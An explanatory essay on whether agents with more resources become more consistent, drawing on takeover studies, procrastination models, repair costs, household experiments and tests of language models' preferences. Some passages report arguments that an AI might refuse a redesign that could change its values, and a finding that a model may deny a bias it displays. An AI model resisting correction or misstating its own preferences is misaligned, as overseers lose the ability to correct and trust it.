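Takeovers show how losses vary with size among real companies, because the stakes are high and the stock market reacts within days. Researchers usually measure the buyer's abnormal return, which is the change in its share price around the announcement beyond what the market's overall movement would predict.

Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz's *Firm size and the gains from acquisitions* (2004) studied 12,023 acquisitions by public companies from 1980 to 2001. The average abnormal return was 1.1 percent, yet the buyers' shareholders lost an average of $25.2 million per announcement, or about $303 billion in total.

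Both figures can be right because the percentage average counts every company equally. Suppose nine companies worth $100 million each gain 2 percent on their deals, and one worth $10 billion loses 1 percent. The average return is 1.7 percent, but the nine small companies gain a total of $18 million while the large one loses $100 million.

The size gap remains when researchers account for how the buyer paid and whether it bought a public company, a private company or a subsidiary. According to the NBER's summary of the same research, *Big Firms Lose Value in Acquisitions*, a small company's acquisition has a return 1.55 percentage points higher than a comparable one by a large company.

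Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale*, traced the very large total loss to buyers' shareholders from 1998 to 2001 to a small number of acquisition announcements by companies with extremely high valuations. Without those announcements, buyers' shareholders would have gained overall. The losses were so large relative to the prices paid that bad deals probably don't explain all of them. If a company pays $1 billion for a business and its market value falls by $3 billion, investors have probably also changed their minds about what the buyer was worth before the deal.

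### A simpler explanation of the size gap

Schneider and Spalt (2022), in *Bidder and Target Size Effects in M&A Are Not Driven by Overconfidence*, argue that much of this pattern is arithmetic rather than evidence that large companies choose worse deals. In their sample of about 27,000 American takeovers from 1981 to 2014, the smallest fifth of buyers had returns about 3 percentage points higher than the largest fifth. Among purchases of similar size, however, large buyers did worse than small ones when they bought non-public companies but better when they bought public ones.

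The table shows how this can happen when a small and a large buyer make exactly the same $100 million purchase.

| Result of the purchase | Return for a buyer worth $1 billion | Return for a buyer worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 5 cents per dollar spent | +0.5% | +0.05% |
| Loses 5 cents per dollar spent | −0.5% | −0.05% |

The large buyer looks worse when the deal makes money and better when it loses money, although both buyers chose equally well. In Schneider and Spalt's data, on average, purchases of non-public companies created value for the buyer and purchases of public companies destroyed it. If the managers of large companies were simply more overconfident, they should have done worse with both kinds of target.

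This also helps explain why small buyers do better when researchers estimate a single size gap for all deals, since about 86 percent of the deals in the sample were for non-public companies, where small buyers have the advantage. Schneider and Spalt's evidence is correlational, and they don't claim that overconfidence is unimportant in takeovers generally. Still, the reversal is hard to explain if large companies just make bigger errors per dollar.

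Large companies may still lose more per dollar because of the kinds of deals they make. Purchases of public companies made up fewer than 4,000 of the deals but about 64 percent of the money spent, and they were on average more than ten times as large as the others. A company that starts buying public companies as it grows can move from deals that usually make money to deals that usually lose it, without getting worse at either kind.

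On the other hand, large buyers spend less on each purchase relative to their size. On a logarithmic scale, buyer size had a correlation of 0.71 with target size, but −0.4 with the target's size relative to the buyer. These figures imply that a buyer ten times as large makes a purchase about five times as large, which puts the exponent b in the growth formula at roughly 0.7. The estimate is rough, partly because the sample leaves out deals worth less than 1 percent of the buyer. At the same loss per dollar, the larger buyer would have to make about twice as many purchases to lose the same share of its wealth.

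### How much of the loss is incoherence

Most of the leading explanations for bad acquisitions don't require incoherence. An overconfident manager who expects a merger to save $500 million when it will save $100 million may have consistent beliefs and preferences. The manager is wrong about the merger, just as the misguided bettor was wrong about the coin.

Managers may also buy companies because running a larger business brings them more pay and prestige. The manager can be acting consistently even though the shareholders pay for it. The company as a whole comes closer to incoherence, since its managers and owners want different things, like the departments of the furniture maker. But if a manager always gets their way, the company can still act quite consistently, though against its owners' interests.

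A buyer whose shares are overvalued may not be making a mistake. If a company's shares are worth $80 but sell for $100, paying for another business with shares is a good deal for the company. Investors may take the offer as a sign that the shares are overpriced and sell them. The announcement then reveals a loss that the acquisition didn't cause. In *Do Acquirers With More Uncertain Growth Prospects Gain Less From Acquisitions?* (2004), Moeller and colleagues concluded that their evidence fits best with models in which some parties know more than others, though models based on managers' psychology or on mistaken valuations explained part of it.

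A clearer case of incoherence would be a company that buys a business to diversify, sells it three years later to focus on its main business, and pays bankers and lawyers both times. Announcement returns can't identify such cases because they cover only the first few days. Incoherence therefore accounts for an unknown part of the $303 billion, probably much less than all of it.

### When one decision can ruin the agent

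In the takeover examples, even a bad purchase leaves the buyer with something. Suppose instead that an agent makes a series of major commitments, each with an independent 1 percent chance of destroying it. Its chance of surviving n commitments is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90 percent for 10 commitments, 50 percent for 70 and 10 percent for 230. Greater starting wealth improves these odds only if it lowers the 1 percent risk.

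If the agent could reduce the risk to 0.1 percent per commitment by taking more care, its chance of surviving 70 commitments would rise from 50 to about 93 percent. At the original risk, an agent has an even chance of lasting about 70 years if it makes one commitment a year, but only about seven years if it makes ten a year.

Contradictory policies can create this kind of risk. If a state promises to defend an ally but leads the ally's enemy to believe it will stay out, the enemy may attack and draw the state into a war it would have avoided by following either policy alone. If the enemy is strong enough to conquer it, the state may lose everything, however large its reserves were.

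Large agents can often avoid such risks by splitting a commitment. A retailer can open one shop in a new country before opening 200, and an investor can buy many companies instead of one. But a state can't split a war this way, and a company can't easily test a merger with a rival of its own size. The takeover data suggest that as companies grow, they tend to risk a smaller share of their resources on each purchase, so the largest ones may face fewer decisions that could ruin them.

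Splitting resources among many independent commitments lowers the risk of losing everything, but it doesn't reduce the average loss. Suppose one agent stakes everything on a single commitment each round, with a 1 percent chance of losing it all. Another divides its resources equally among 100 commitments each round, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failing. Both lose an average of 1 percent per round. If neither has any income, the first is about equally likely to have everything or nothing after 70 rounds, while the second will very probably keep between 40 and 60 percent. With some income, the second can also make up its losses along the way, which the first cannot do once it has lost everything.

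The calculation depends on the failures being independent, and an incoherent agent's failures may not be. A bank that makes 10,000 small loans using one faulty formula repeats the same mistake in each loan. If the formula is badly wrong about what happens in a recession, thousands of the loans may fail together.

### How a better option can lead to inaction

So far the agent has behaved the same way whatever the stakes. In *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed that higher stakes can change behaviour for the worse. Their model concerns people with present bias, who give the present extra weight over every later time. Such a person might take $10 today over $12 tomorrow but prefer $12 in 31 days to $10 in 30 days. If she could reconsider after 30 days, she would take the $10.

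Economists often write these preferences in a form that Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, traces to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and Laibson (1997):

**U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)**

Here u₀ is what she gets now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are what she gets in later periods. δ measures ordinary patience, which Blume and Easley called β. In this formula β measures present bias, where 1 means no bias and smaller numbers mean more. Laibson's consumer who kept moving food to the current day had a β of ½ and a δ of 1.

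O'Donoghue and Rabin add a third number, β̂, for what she believes her β will be in the future. If β̂ equals β, she predicts herself correctly. If β̂ is 1, she is completely naive and expects her present bias to be gone by tomorrow. If β̂ is between β and 1, she is partially naive.

In the model, she can do at most one task, and only once. A task costs c when she does it and brings a benefit of v in every later period. Doing it now is worth

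**βδv/(1 − δ) − c**

to her today, while doing it in the next period is worth

**βδ[δv/(1 − δ) − c]**

Waiting delays the benefits, but it also makes the cost look smaller, because β and δ now reduce it too.

In one of the paper's examples, β is 0.6, δ is 0.8 and she is completely naive. She can choose between a free task and a better one that costs 40. The table shows what happens as the benefits of both tasks double and double again. "Waiting" is the value today of the task she expects to do next period.

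| Benefit per period: free task, costly task | Free task now | Costly task now | Waiting | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 20 | 26.4 | 8 | 21.1 | The free task at once |
| 22, 40 | 52.8 | 56 | 57.6 | Nothing, ever |
| 44, 80 | 105.6 | 152 | 134.4 | The costly task at once |

In the middle row, the costly task is now the better one, so she plans to do it. But doing it tomorrow looks slightly better than doing it today, so she waits, and the next day she faces the same choice and waits again. She never does the free task either, because she always expects to do the costly one soon. She ends up doing neither, though without present bias she would value the free task at 88 and the costly one at 120. Greater patience can have the same effect. If δ rises from 0.8 to 0.9 with the original benefits, she also switches from doing the free task to doing nothing.

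Even slight naivety can cause this. In the middle row, she postpones the task forever because she believes her β will be 0.63 when it is really 0.6. Someone with the same present bias who predicts it correctly would wait at most one period, because she would foresee a longer delay and wouldn't accept it. As with Yariv and Laibson's consumer, who paid fees to undo her own trades, inconsistency mainly harms someone who doesn't foresee it.

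More resources can leave a person worse off by adding options. Suppose someone with the middle-row benefits can't afford the cost of 40. The free task is then her only option, and she does it at once because it is worth 52.8 now and only 42.2 if she waits. She receives 22 in every later period, while a richer person with the same preferences and beliefs receives nothing.

O'Donoghue and Rabin apply the idea to retirement savings. Someone has $10,000 in an account paying 1 percent. She could easily move the money to an account paying 6 percent, but she plans to search for one paying 6.2 percent. Over 30 years, moving to the 6 percent account would add about $44,000, and the 6.2 percent account would add only about $3,300 more. If she had just $1,000, she might not think the search worthwhile and would move the money to the 6 percent account straight away. Because she has $10,000, she may plan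 to search, put it off for years and leave the money where it is.

Higher stakes don't always have this effect. If there is only one task, larger benefits make a naive person more likely to do it. If there is a limit to how much extra effort can achieve, large enough benefits make her act, as in the last row of the table. The effect is strongest when more effort always improves the result, but by less and less. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in this case a sufficiently patient person who is at all naive never acts.

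Outside the model, a deadline may force her to act, or she may learn from her broken plans, although O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that this learning is slow. She may also make a quick repair first. Someone who covers a leaking roof with a tarp avoids the worst damage but has less reason to fix the roof properly.

Savings data are consistent with procrastination over important goals. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite Madrian and Shea's (2000) study of employees at one firm. When the firm enrolled employees in the retirement plan automatically, 86 percent took part, compared with 37 percent when they had to sign up. The Center for Retirement Research's *Procrastinators Are Not Big Savers* describes a study of more than 155,000 workers that classed people as procrastinators if they waited until the last day of open enrollment. Up to one in five waited that long, and they made different retirement saving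 decisions from the others. Neither finding shows that people delay more when more money is at stake, which is the model's distinctive prediction.

Repairing an inconsistency is itself a task that takes effort once and benefits the agent in every later period. A rich agent that misjudges its future behaviour might therefore keep planning a thorough repair and never make even an easy one.

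## Whether resources buy consistency

Even an agent that never procrastinates has to decide whether repairing an inconsistency is worth the resources it takes, and that depends heavily on how much the agent owns.

### When a repair pays for itself

Suppose a fault costs its owner 0.1 percent of wealth a year and would cost 50,000 to fix. An owner with 1 million loses 1,000 a year, or 20,000 over twenty years, so it is cheaper to live with the fault. An owner with 1 billion loses 1 million a year, so the repair pays for itself in about 18 days.

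In general, if a fault costs a fraction f of wealth W each year, a repair costing C pays for itself within T years when

**f · W · T > C**

With these numbers and twenty years to recover the cost, repair becomes worthwhile once the owner has 2.5 million. If the owner could earn 5 percent a year by investing the 50,000 instead, the threshold would rise to about 4 million. If the fault cost a fixed 1,000 a year, there would be no such threshold, because the owner's wealth would not affect whether repair was worthwhile.

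Most agents have more than one fault. The table is for a hypothetical agent with four, which cost 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 percent of wealth a year. Each would cost 50,000 to fix, and the owner again plans twenty years ahead.

| Owner's wealth | Faults worth fixing | Yearly loss from the rest | Share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | none | 1,111 | 0.1111% |
| 10 million | the largest | 1,110 | 0.0111% |
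| 100 million | the two largest | 1,100 | 0.0011% |
| 1 billion | the three largest | 1,000 | 0.0001% |

Large owners remove the faults that cost them most and keep the rest. Any fault that costs more than 2,500 a year is worth fixing, so those that remain each cost no more than that, however rich the owner is. In the growth formula, c is about 1 here, which is enough to cancel the effect of stakes growing in proportion to wealth.

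The result is less favourable if small faults are more common than large ones. Suppose the agent has one fault of the largest size, ten of the next, a hundred of the next and a thousand of the smallest. Each group costs 0.1 percent of wealth a year. The owner of 1 million loses 0.4 percent a year. The owner of 1 billion fixes the 111 larger faults for 5.55 million and still loses 0.1 percent, or 1 million a year, to the thousand smallest. Here c is only about 0.2.

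Repair may also cost more for a larger agent. A bank that uses one faulty formula everywhere can correct it at head office, but a bank whose managers all make the same mistake has to retrain each of them. If fixing the first fault always cost 5 percent of the owner's wealth, the repair would take fifty years to pay for itself, however wealthy the owner was.

The owner also has to find the fault. If an inspection costs 10,000 and only one in ten finds a fault, finding and fixing each fault costs 150,000 on average, and the threshold rises from 2.5 million to 7.5 million.

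### Omohundro's argument for self-repair

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an influential argument that powerful AI systems will make such repairs. In his 2007 *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, he described a self-improving system as one that has a model of its own program and hardware, can learn from watching itself run, and can change any part of itself. He said no such system existed yet.

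Omohundro reasoned that an agent that doesn't behave like an expected utility maximizer can lose money, energy or time without getting anything it values in return. A system that can study itself and is trying to improve will therefore look for these weaknesses and remove them. By contrast, natural selection removes only the weaknesses that predators or rivals are currently exploiting. He thinks this is why people reason well in situations that were common during human evolution and less well in others.

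If he is right, a self-improving agent could fix a flaw before anyone exploited it. In the earlier example, the exploiter had to spend 10,000 on a search, which was worthwhile only if the agent exposed at least 10 million. An agent that found and fixed the flaw before exposing that much would never lose anything to the exploiter.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His talk from the same year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), includes an example of self-cancelling effort in which a driver with circular preferences about Memphis, New York and Chicago wastes time and energy going from one city to the next.

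In the same talk, he says a system will want to eliminate all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". His Stanford talk gives a rule for deciding when doing so would take too many resources. If two programs share a fixed amount of memory, and extra memory speeds each one up by less and less, the system should divide the memory so that one more unit would speed up either program by the same amount. He applies the same rule to other resources, including the time a system spends thinking about how to think.

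Under this rule, a system should stop repairing its inconsistencies when its next hour of computing would do more good elsewhere. Omohundro's argument therefore supports complete consistency only if the resources needed for repairs stay small compared with what the repairs save. If the last few inconsistencies are hard to find and do little harm, a system that follows his principle should keep them.

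*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of his argument, points out that people fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks but don't generally lose money repeatedly to blatant exploitation. An AI system with similar abilities would therefore be under little pressure to become fully rational. The objection is strongest for losses to exploiters and less convincing for the driver, who runs out of fuel without being exploited by anyone.

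### Three routes to consistency

Grace describes three ways an agent might become consistent, two of which don't depend on the agent trying to repair itself. The agent may have an incentive to reform its own preferences, the people or processes that produce it may have an incentive to make it more coherent, and coherent agents may have an advantage in competition with incoherent ones.

In one of her examples, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant wants its user to have both a good membership and more money, it has a reason to weigh the two consistently. If it doesn't notice the problem, its user or maker has a reason to fix it.

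An assistant's makers may want to change it even if it is already coherent. Suppose it always values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and less on other days, while its owner would never pay $13 for one. The assistant's preferences don't conflict with one another, but it and its owner together waste money every Tuesday.

As an agent's resources grow, the first two routes could get stronger while the third weakens. A richer agent can put more into self-repair, and a company has more reason to check a system that controls a billion dollars than one that orders lunch. But an agent with a large lead over its rivals may face less competitive pressure, as firms do when they have plenty of slack.

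Grace says that nobody knows how strong these forces are. They haven't made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. In the Allais paradox, for instance, many people still make a pair of choices between gambles that violates the independence axiom. There may also have been pressure the other way, since hypocrisy can benefit social animals. Grace adds that this history may be a poor guide to AI, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans a very long time to develop. The strength of the pressure also depends on how hard reform is, which differs between a brain and a program.

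### Whether an incoherent agent has a reason to change

Grace also doubts that an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, necessarily want to become more coherent. Elsewhere she has asked why such an agent would have more reason to become more coherent than less coherent.

Her puzzle starts with an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It is willing to buy an apple for $2 and then sell it for $1, losing a dollar without minding either trade. It is just as willing to buy an apple for $1 and sell it for $2, gaining a dollar. By repeating such trades, it could end up with any amount of money without ever choosing an option it considered worse than the alternative.

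The problem can spread to other goods. If the fruit agent thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, then bread is worth one apple by one of its exchange rates and two apples by the other. When its preferences imply that so many things are equally good, the agent may not prefer repairing them to making them even more inconsistent. It loses money if it does nothing, but it regarded every step toward that loss as an improvement.

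Grace notes that people with slightly inconsistent tastes don't seem to be indifferent between everything, and her impression is that they become more coherent over time. They may not follow their preferences through every possible chain of trades. Someone who misprices apples can still be sure that $100 is better than $10, and can use that comparison as a reason to correct the prices. This account is plausible for people, but it doesn't show that every kind of agent would reason the same way.

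Her puzzle is mainly a problem for the first route. An owner who loses money through an incoherent assistant has a clear reason to change it, even if the assistant has no clear reason to change itself. Competition also works without the agent's agreement, because a firm that keeps losing money may close even if the people running it don't mind the loss.

### What else the agent could lose by repairing itself

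Bales lists several drawbacks of making an AI system consistent. One is that the same effort could improve something else. An AI system might gain more from learning about financial markets than from removing its last few circular preferences. The same conclusion follows from Omohundro's rule about dividing resources.

Consistency also takes computation. An agent could not feasibly maximize expected utility by considering every detailed way the world could be. With 30 yes-or-no facts to track, it would have about a billion combinations to check, and with 100 it would have about 10³⁰. Each extra fact doubles the work, so a thousand times as much computing power would let the agent handle only about ten more facts.

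Bales doesn't think this rules out consistency. An agent can stay consistent by describing the world in less detail, though what it leaves out may matter, or by using a method that only approximates the best choice. Both options have drawbacks that more computing power may not remove.

A third cost arises when an AI system designs its successor. A consistent successor to the fruit agent must lack at least one of its three preferences. Suppose the present agent prefers quince to apple, but the successor prefers apple to quince. The successor will pay a cent to swap a quince for an apple, and the present agent will consider the apple a worse fruit. Bales notes that this is a cost only if the present agent cares about the outcome itself, whoever brings it about.

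The fruit agent might accept that cost anyway, because its successor would pay a cent once and then keep the apple, while the present agent could go on paying three cents a round. But the stakes may be much higher than a cent, and the agent may not know which of its values the repair will change. *AI prediction case study 5* argues that an agent that only partly understands itself could decide that becoming rational is too dangerous, because it might lose some of its values forever.

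*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* raises a broader version of this worry. It argues that an AI system that improves itself risks creating a powerful competitor, because there is currently no reliable way to ensure that a more capable system shares its maker's goals. This is a stronger reason to avoid building a completely new system than to avoid correcting two inconsistent prices, so an agent could make many small repairs while refusing the large redesign that would make it fully consistent.

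### Finer preferences and new inconsistencies

Greater intelligence may also create inconsistencies. Bales suggests that a more intelligent agent can notice finer differences between situations and develop preferences about them. This helps the agent deal with a complicated world but leaves it with more preferences to keep consistent.

An agent that distinguishes 10 options has 120 sets of three in which its preferences could form a circle. An agent that distinguishes 100 options has 161,700. If one set in 10,000 forms a circle, the first agent probably has none and the second has about 16. To have no more circles than the first agent, the second would have to be over a thousand times less likely to form one in any given set.

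Bales also cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who reported that many nonhuman animals come close to obeying axioms that people violate. Bales treats both points as suggestive. The comparison between species is hard to interpret because choosing between two kinds of seed is a simpler problem for a pigeon than choosing a pension is for a person. Researchers can, however, test AI models of different sizes on the same problem.

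A finer description of the world doesn't necessarily make an agent lose more. The 16 circles might involve options it rarely encounters, or differences too small to matter. If they caused large losses, the repair calculation would apply to them too. The growth formula depends on whether the agent's ability to repair inconsistencies that cause large losses grows faster than the number of new ones.

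### Dutch households and their wealth

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) provides some evidence on whether rich people are more consistent. It reports an online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands.

Each person solved 25 problems. In each one, they divided points between two accounts, knowing that a computer would later pick one account at random and that only the points in that account would count. Adding a point to one of the accounts took more than one point from the other. For example, a person might be able to put 100 points in the first account, 50 in the second, or any mixture that gave up two points in the first for each point in the second. The researchers paid each person for one of the 25 problems, at 25 euro cents a point, so nobody could win more than €25.

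A cautious person could split the points evenly while a bolder one put everything into the cheaper account, and both could be perfectly consistent. Choi and colleagues therefore measured consistency with Afriat's index, which doesn't depend on how bold people are. The average score was 0.881 out of 1. Scores were 3.3 percentage points higher for people with high incomes than for those with low incomes, 2.6 percentage points higher for people with more education than for those with less, and 5.1 percentage points higher for the young than for the old.

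The team then compared the wealth of 517 households with the score of the person who managed each household's finances. Among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures, those where this person scored one standard deviation higher had about 18 percent more wealth. In the published version, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) put the figure at 15 to 19 percent.

Poorer households were also somewhat less consistent in the supermarket data from the American Midwest. But neither this result nor the Dutch one shows that wealth makes people consistent. Choi and colleagues think the Dutch link arises mainly because people with better decision-making ability accumulate more wealth. They found that people who scored one standard deviation higher were 4.7 percentage points more likely to own a home, and home ownership has large tax advantages in the Netherlands.

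### How far the Dutch data separate wealth from ability

Choi and colleagues controlled for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and how long people expected to live, to check whether any of these explained the link. None of them changed the estimate much.

The researchers also used the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each extra correct answer was associated with about 12 percent more wealth. Controlling for test scores somewhat weakened the estimated link between consistency and wealth but didn't remove it. Consistency and test scores had a correlation of only 0.19, so the experiment measured something that the test did not.

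These checks make it less likely that education or quick thinking explains the whole link between wealth and consistency, but they don't show which causes the other. Good decisions may make people rich, but wealthy people may also get more practice at financial decisions, or pay for advice and learn from it. Researchers can't separate these explanations with a survey that records wealth and consistency at about the same time.

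Differences in ability may not be needed to explain most differences in wealth. Choi and colleagues cite Scholz and others (2006), who used detailed earnings histories and a standard model of saving to account for more than 80 percent of the variation in wealth between households. Ability could still have an effect, but the correlation between wealth and consistency could also reflect parts of people's earnings that the Dutch survey didn't record.

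The income gap in consistency is modest. Even if higher income caused all of it, and Afriat's index measured the loss per euro (which it does only roughly), the 3.3-point gap would reduce a loss of about 13.5 percent by a quarter. That is far too little to offset a tenfold increase in the amount a person stakes.

A high consistency score can also come from a simple rule that leads to bad choices. Someone who always puts every point into the first account is perfectly consistent, as if only that account mattered. The two accounts are equally likely to count, so this person often loses points by choosing the account that yields fewer. Twenty-nine participants almost always chose the same end of the line. When Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of everyone's choices to detect this mistake, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. An agent that becomes consistent by adopting a crude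 rule may therefore end up worse off.

### When scarcity makes people more consistent

American experiments found that people with less money are sometimes more consistent. In *Scarcity Frames Value*, Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan (2015) asked people to imagine lying on a hot beach while a friend offers to fetch their favourite beer. Participants named the highest price they would pay, knowing the friend would buy the beer only if it cost no more than that. Some were told that the only place selling it was a fancy hotel, and others that it was a run-down grocery store.

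The beer is the same and they will drink it on the same beach, so who sells it shouldn't affect what it is worth to them. The table gives the average answers of 1,898 people from a nationally representative US sample.

| Household income | Beer from the hotel | Beer from the grocery store | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher half | $6.80 | $5.46 | $1.34 |
| Lower half | $6.21 | $5.71 | $0.50 |

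The difference was statistically significant only for the higher-income half. Someone whose answers matched that half's averages would buy a $6 beer from the hotel but refuse it at that price from the store. Two smaller experiments had similar results. But in the national sample, the evidence that income affected the gap was weaker when the researchers used exact income instead of splitting people into halves.

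Shah and colleagues think people who are short of money automatically compare a purchase with other things they need, such as lunch or a bus fare. Those needs stay the same whoever sells the beer. In a separate experiment with 103 people, those with lower incomes were more likely to say they would think about what else the money could buy, while those with higher incomes were more likely to mention where the beer came from.

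Shah and colleagues found that lower-income and higher-income people both expected a hotel to charge more than a grocery store, so expecting equal prices doesn't seem to explain why the lower-income group gave steadier answers. They also report that their results held when they created scarcity experimentally. This helps because people with low incomes differ from others in many ways, and an experiment can change scarcity without changing a person's ability. Scarcity didn't eliminate every such effect they tested.

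*Scarcity improves economic valuations when cognitively salient* describes a later, preregistered experiment with 3,442 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Irrelevant details again tended to affect people less when their income was scarcer. The improvement among low earners was clearest when scarcity was on their minds.

### Why the studies disagree

Higher-income people were more consistent in the Dutch experiment but less consistent in the American one, perhaps partly because the tasks require different things. The Dutch experiment tested whether people could make 25 abstract choices fit together, which probably rewards careful calculation. The American question about beer tested whether they had a steady sense of what a few dollars were worth to them, and being short of money gives people a reason to develop one.

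The repair calculation fits the beer result well. Working out exactly what a beer is worth takes some effort, and a one-dollar error matters less to someone with more money. But by the same reasoning, rich people should have chosen carelessly in the Dutch experiment, where the stakes were also small, and they did better there. Greater ability among wealthier people could explain this, as Choi and colleagues believe.

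If both explanations are right, giving a person more money without changing their ability might make them slightly less consistent about small purchases but more consistent about large ones, where they have more to lose and can pay for advice. Neither study tests this directly, since one used stakes of at most €25 and the other used a hypothetical beer purchase.

Bankruptcy records can't show whether the lottery winners Hankins and colleagues studied made more consistent choices after winning. A better test would give similar winners of large and small prizes the same Dutch budget problems, along with some real decisions about larger sums.

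## What tests of AI systems show

The Dutch survey couldn't show whether wealth makes people consistent or consistent people become wealthy. AI models allow a more direct test, because researchers can give the same questions to weaker and stronger models and compare how consistent each model's answers are.

Incoherent preferences are easy to confuse with gullibility and blind spots. An AI system is gullible if it accepts claims it should check, and it has a blind spot if it reliably misjudges some kind of situation. Either fault can cost it money even if its preferences are consistent.

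### Choices between 500 outcomes

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which outcome in each pair they preferred. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property.

Researchers took random sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences formed a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Coin-toss answers would form a circle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable, to below 1 percent for the largest.

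There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so even a 1 percent rate would leave about 207,000 circles. Many of these may come from near-ties, where a model's answer varies between attempts and little is at stake.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether a single scale of value could explain each model's choices. They gave every outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and assumed that a model chooses x over y with probability

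**Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))**

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the average values are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. The larger the model, the more accurately the fitted scale predicted its choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, as an expected utility maximizer would.

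Earlier, smaller-scale tests had similar results. Mazeika and colleagues cite revealed-preference experiments by Raman, Chen, Kim and others, in which language models acted rationally in narrow tasks such as dividing a budget, similar to the problems Choi's team gave Dutch adults.

### What the averages can hide

A model's answer may depend on which option is listed first, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. This is a sensible way to estimate a model's overall preferences, but it can hide a weakness that a trader could exploit. Suppose a model choosing between two equally good items picks the first one listed 70 percent of the time. The combined answers come to 50 percent, which looks like indifference. A trader who always lists the new item first could get the model to swap 70 percent of the time, perhaps for a small fee. Larger models gave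 steadier answers when the team varied the presentation, so this weakness seems to shrink as models grow, but a low rate of circular preferences in the combined answers doesn't show that it has gone.

Consistency in one kind of question may not carry over to another. In paired choices, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose as if one Japanese life were worth roughly ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny favouring any country's people if asked directly. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they valued most in just over 60 percent of cases.

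Larger models may even be less consistent about time. The team offered them $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers closely fit a hyperbolic curve, on which a dollar that arrives in t months is worth 1/(1 + kt) dollars today. This kind of curve fit better as models got larger. If k is 0.1, $1,080 in a month is worth $982 today, so the model would take $1,000 now. But $1,080 in 13 months is worth $470 today and $1,000 in 12 months only $455, so it would wait for the $1,080. If it applied the same curve again a year later, it would switch to the $1,000, like Laibson's consumer who kept moving food to the current day. The experiment didn't test for such reversals, because one of the options was always immediate.

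None of this gives the cost of incoherence in money. The models stated preferences about imaginary outcomes, and nobody tried to trade with them.

### Goldstein's argument that language models must be exploitable

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that no amount of computing power will make large language models (LLMs) fully consistent. A model gives each possible answer a probability, and in his main example these probabilities come from four rankings of options A, B and C. The table shows which option is higher in each ranking when the choice is between two.

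| Ranking | Probability | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B > C > A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C > A > B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C > B > A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| More probable answer | | A, 0.6 | B, 0.6 | C, 0.6 |

If a model is 60 percent likely to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, always giving the more probable answer leaves it open to a money pump. The cycle comes from combining rankings that are each consistent, as happened when three people with consistent rankings chose fruit by majority vote.

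Goldstein applies the same reasoning to bets. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model is unsure which of three estimates of their probabilities is right.

| View | Probability of the view | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The most probable answers are 30 percent for A, 40 percent for B and 30 percent for "A or B", because two of the three views agree on that last figure. If each bet pays $100, the model would buy a bet on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sell a bet on "A or B" for $30. It would owe any winnings to the buyer of the bet it sold, so it would lose $40 whatever happens. A careful person would average the three views and answer 21, 25 and 46 percent, where the first two figures add up to the third.

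### How strong the assumptions are

The argument assumes that a model's probabilities depend on what a question means, not on how it is worded. For example, the model should be as likely to answer yes to "Is A true?" as to answer no to "Is A not true?" Goldstein accepts that a model could escape the argument's conclusion by violating this assumption. After choosing A over B and B over C, it could assign nearly all its probability to A when someone asks about A and C. He thinks this policy would make the model worse at predicting text, because the people who wrote its training text didn't follow it.

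He also assumes that the model is uncertain enough about its own preferences. If one ranking had a probability above 0.5, every choice would follow it and there would be no circle. Spreading probability over enough rankings doesn't guarantee a circle, though Goldstein suggests it does. Suppose A > B > C again has a probability of 0.4, and A > C > B, B > A > C and C > A > B have 0.2 each. The probabilities are the same as before, but now A beats B by 80 to 20, B beats C by 60 to 40 and A beats C by 80 to 20, so the choices are consistent.

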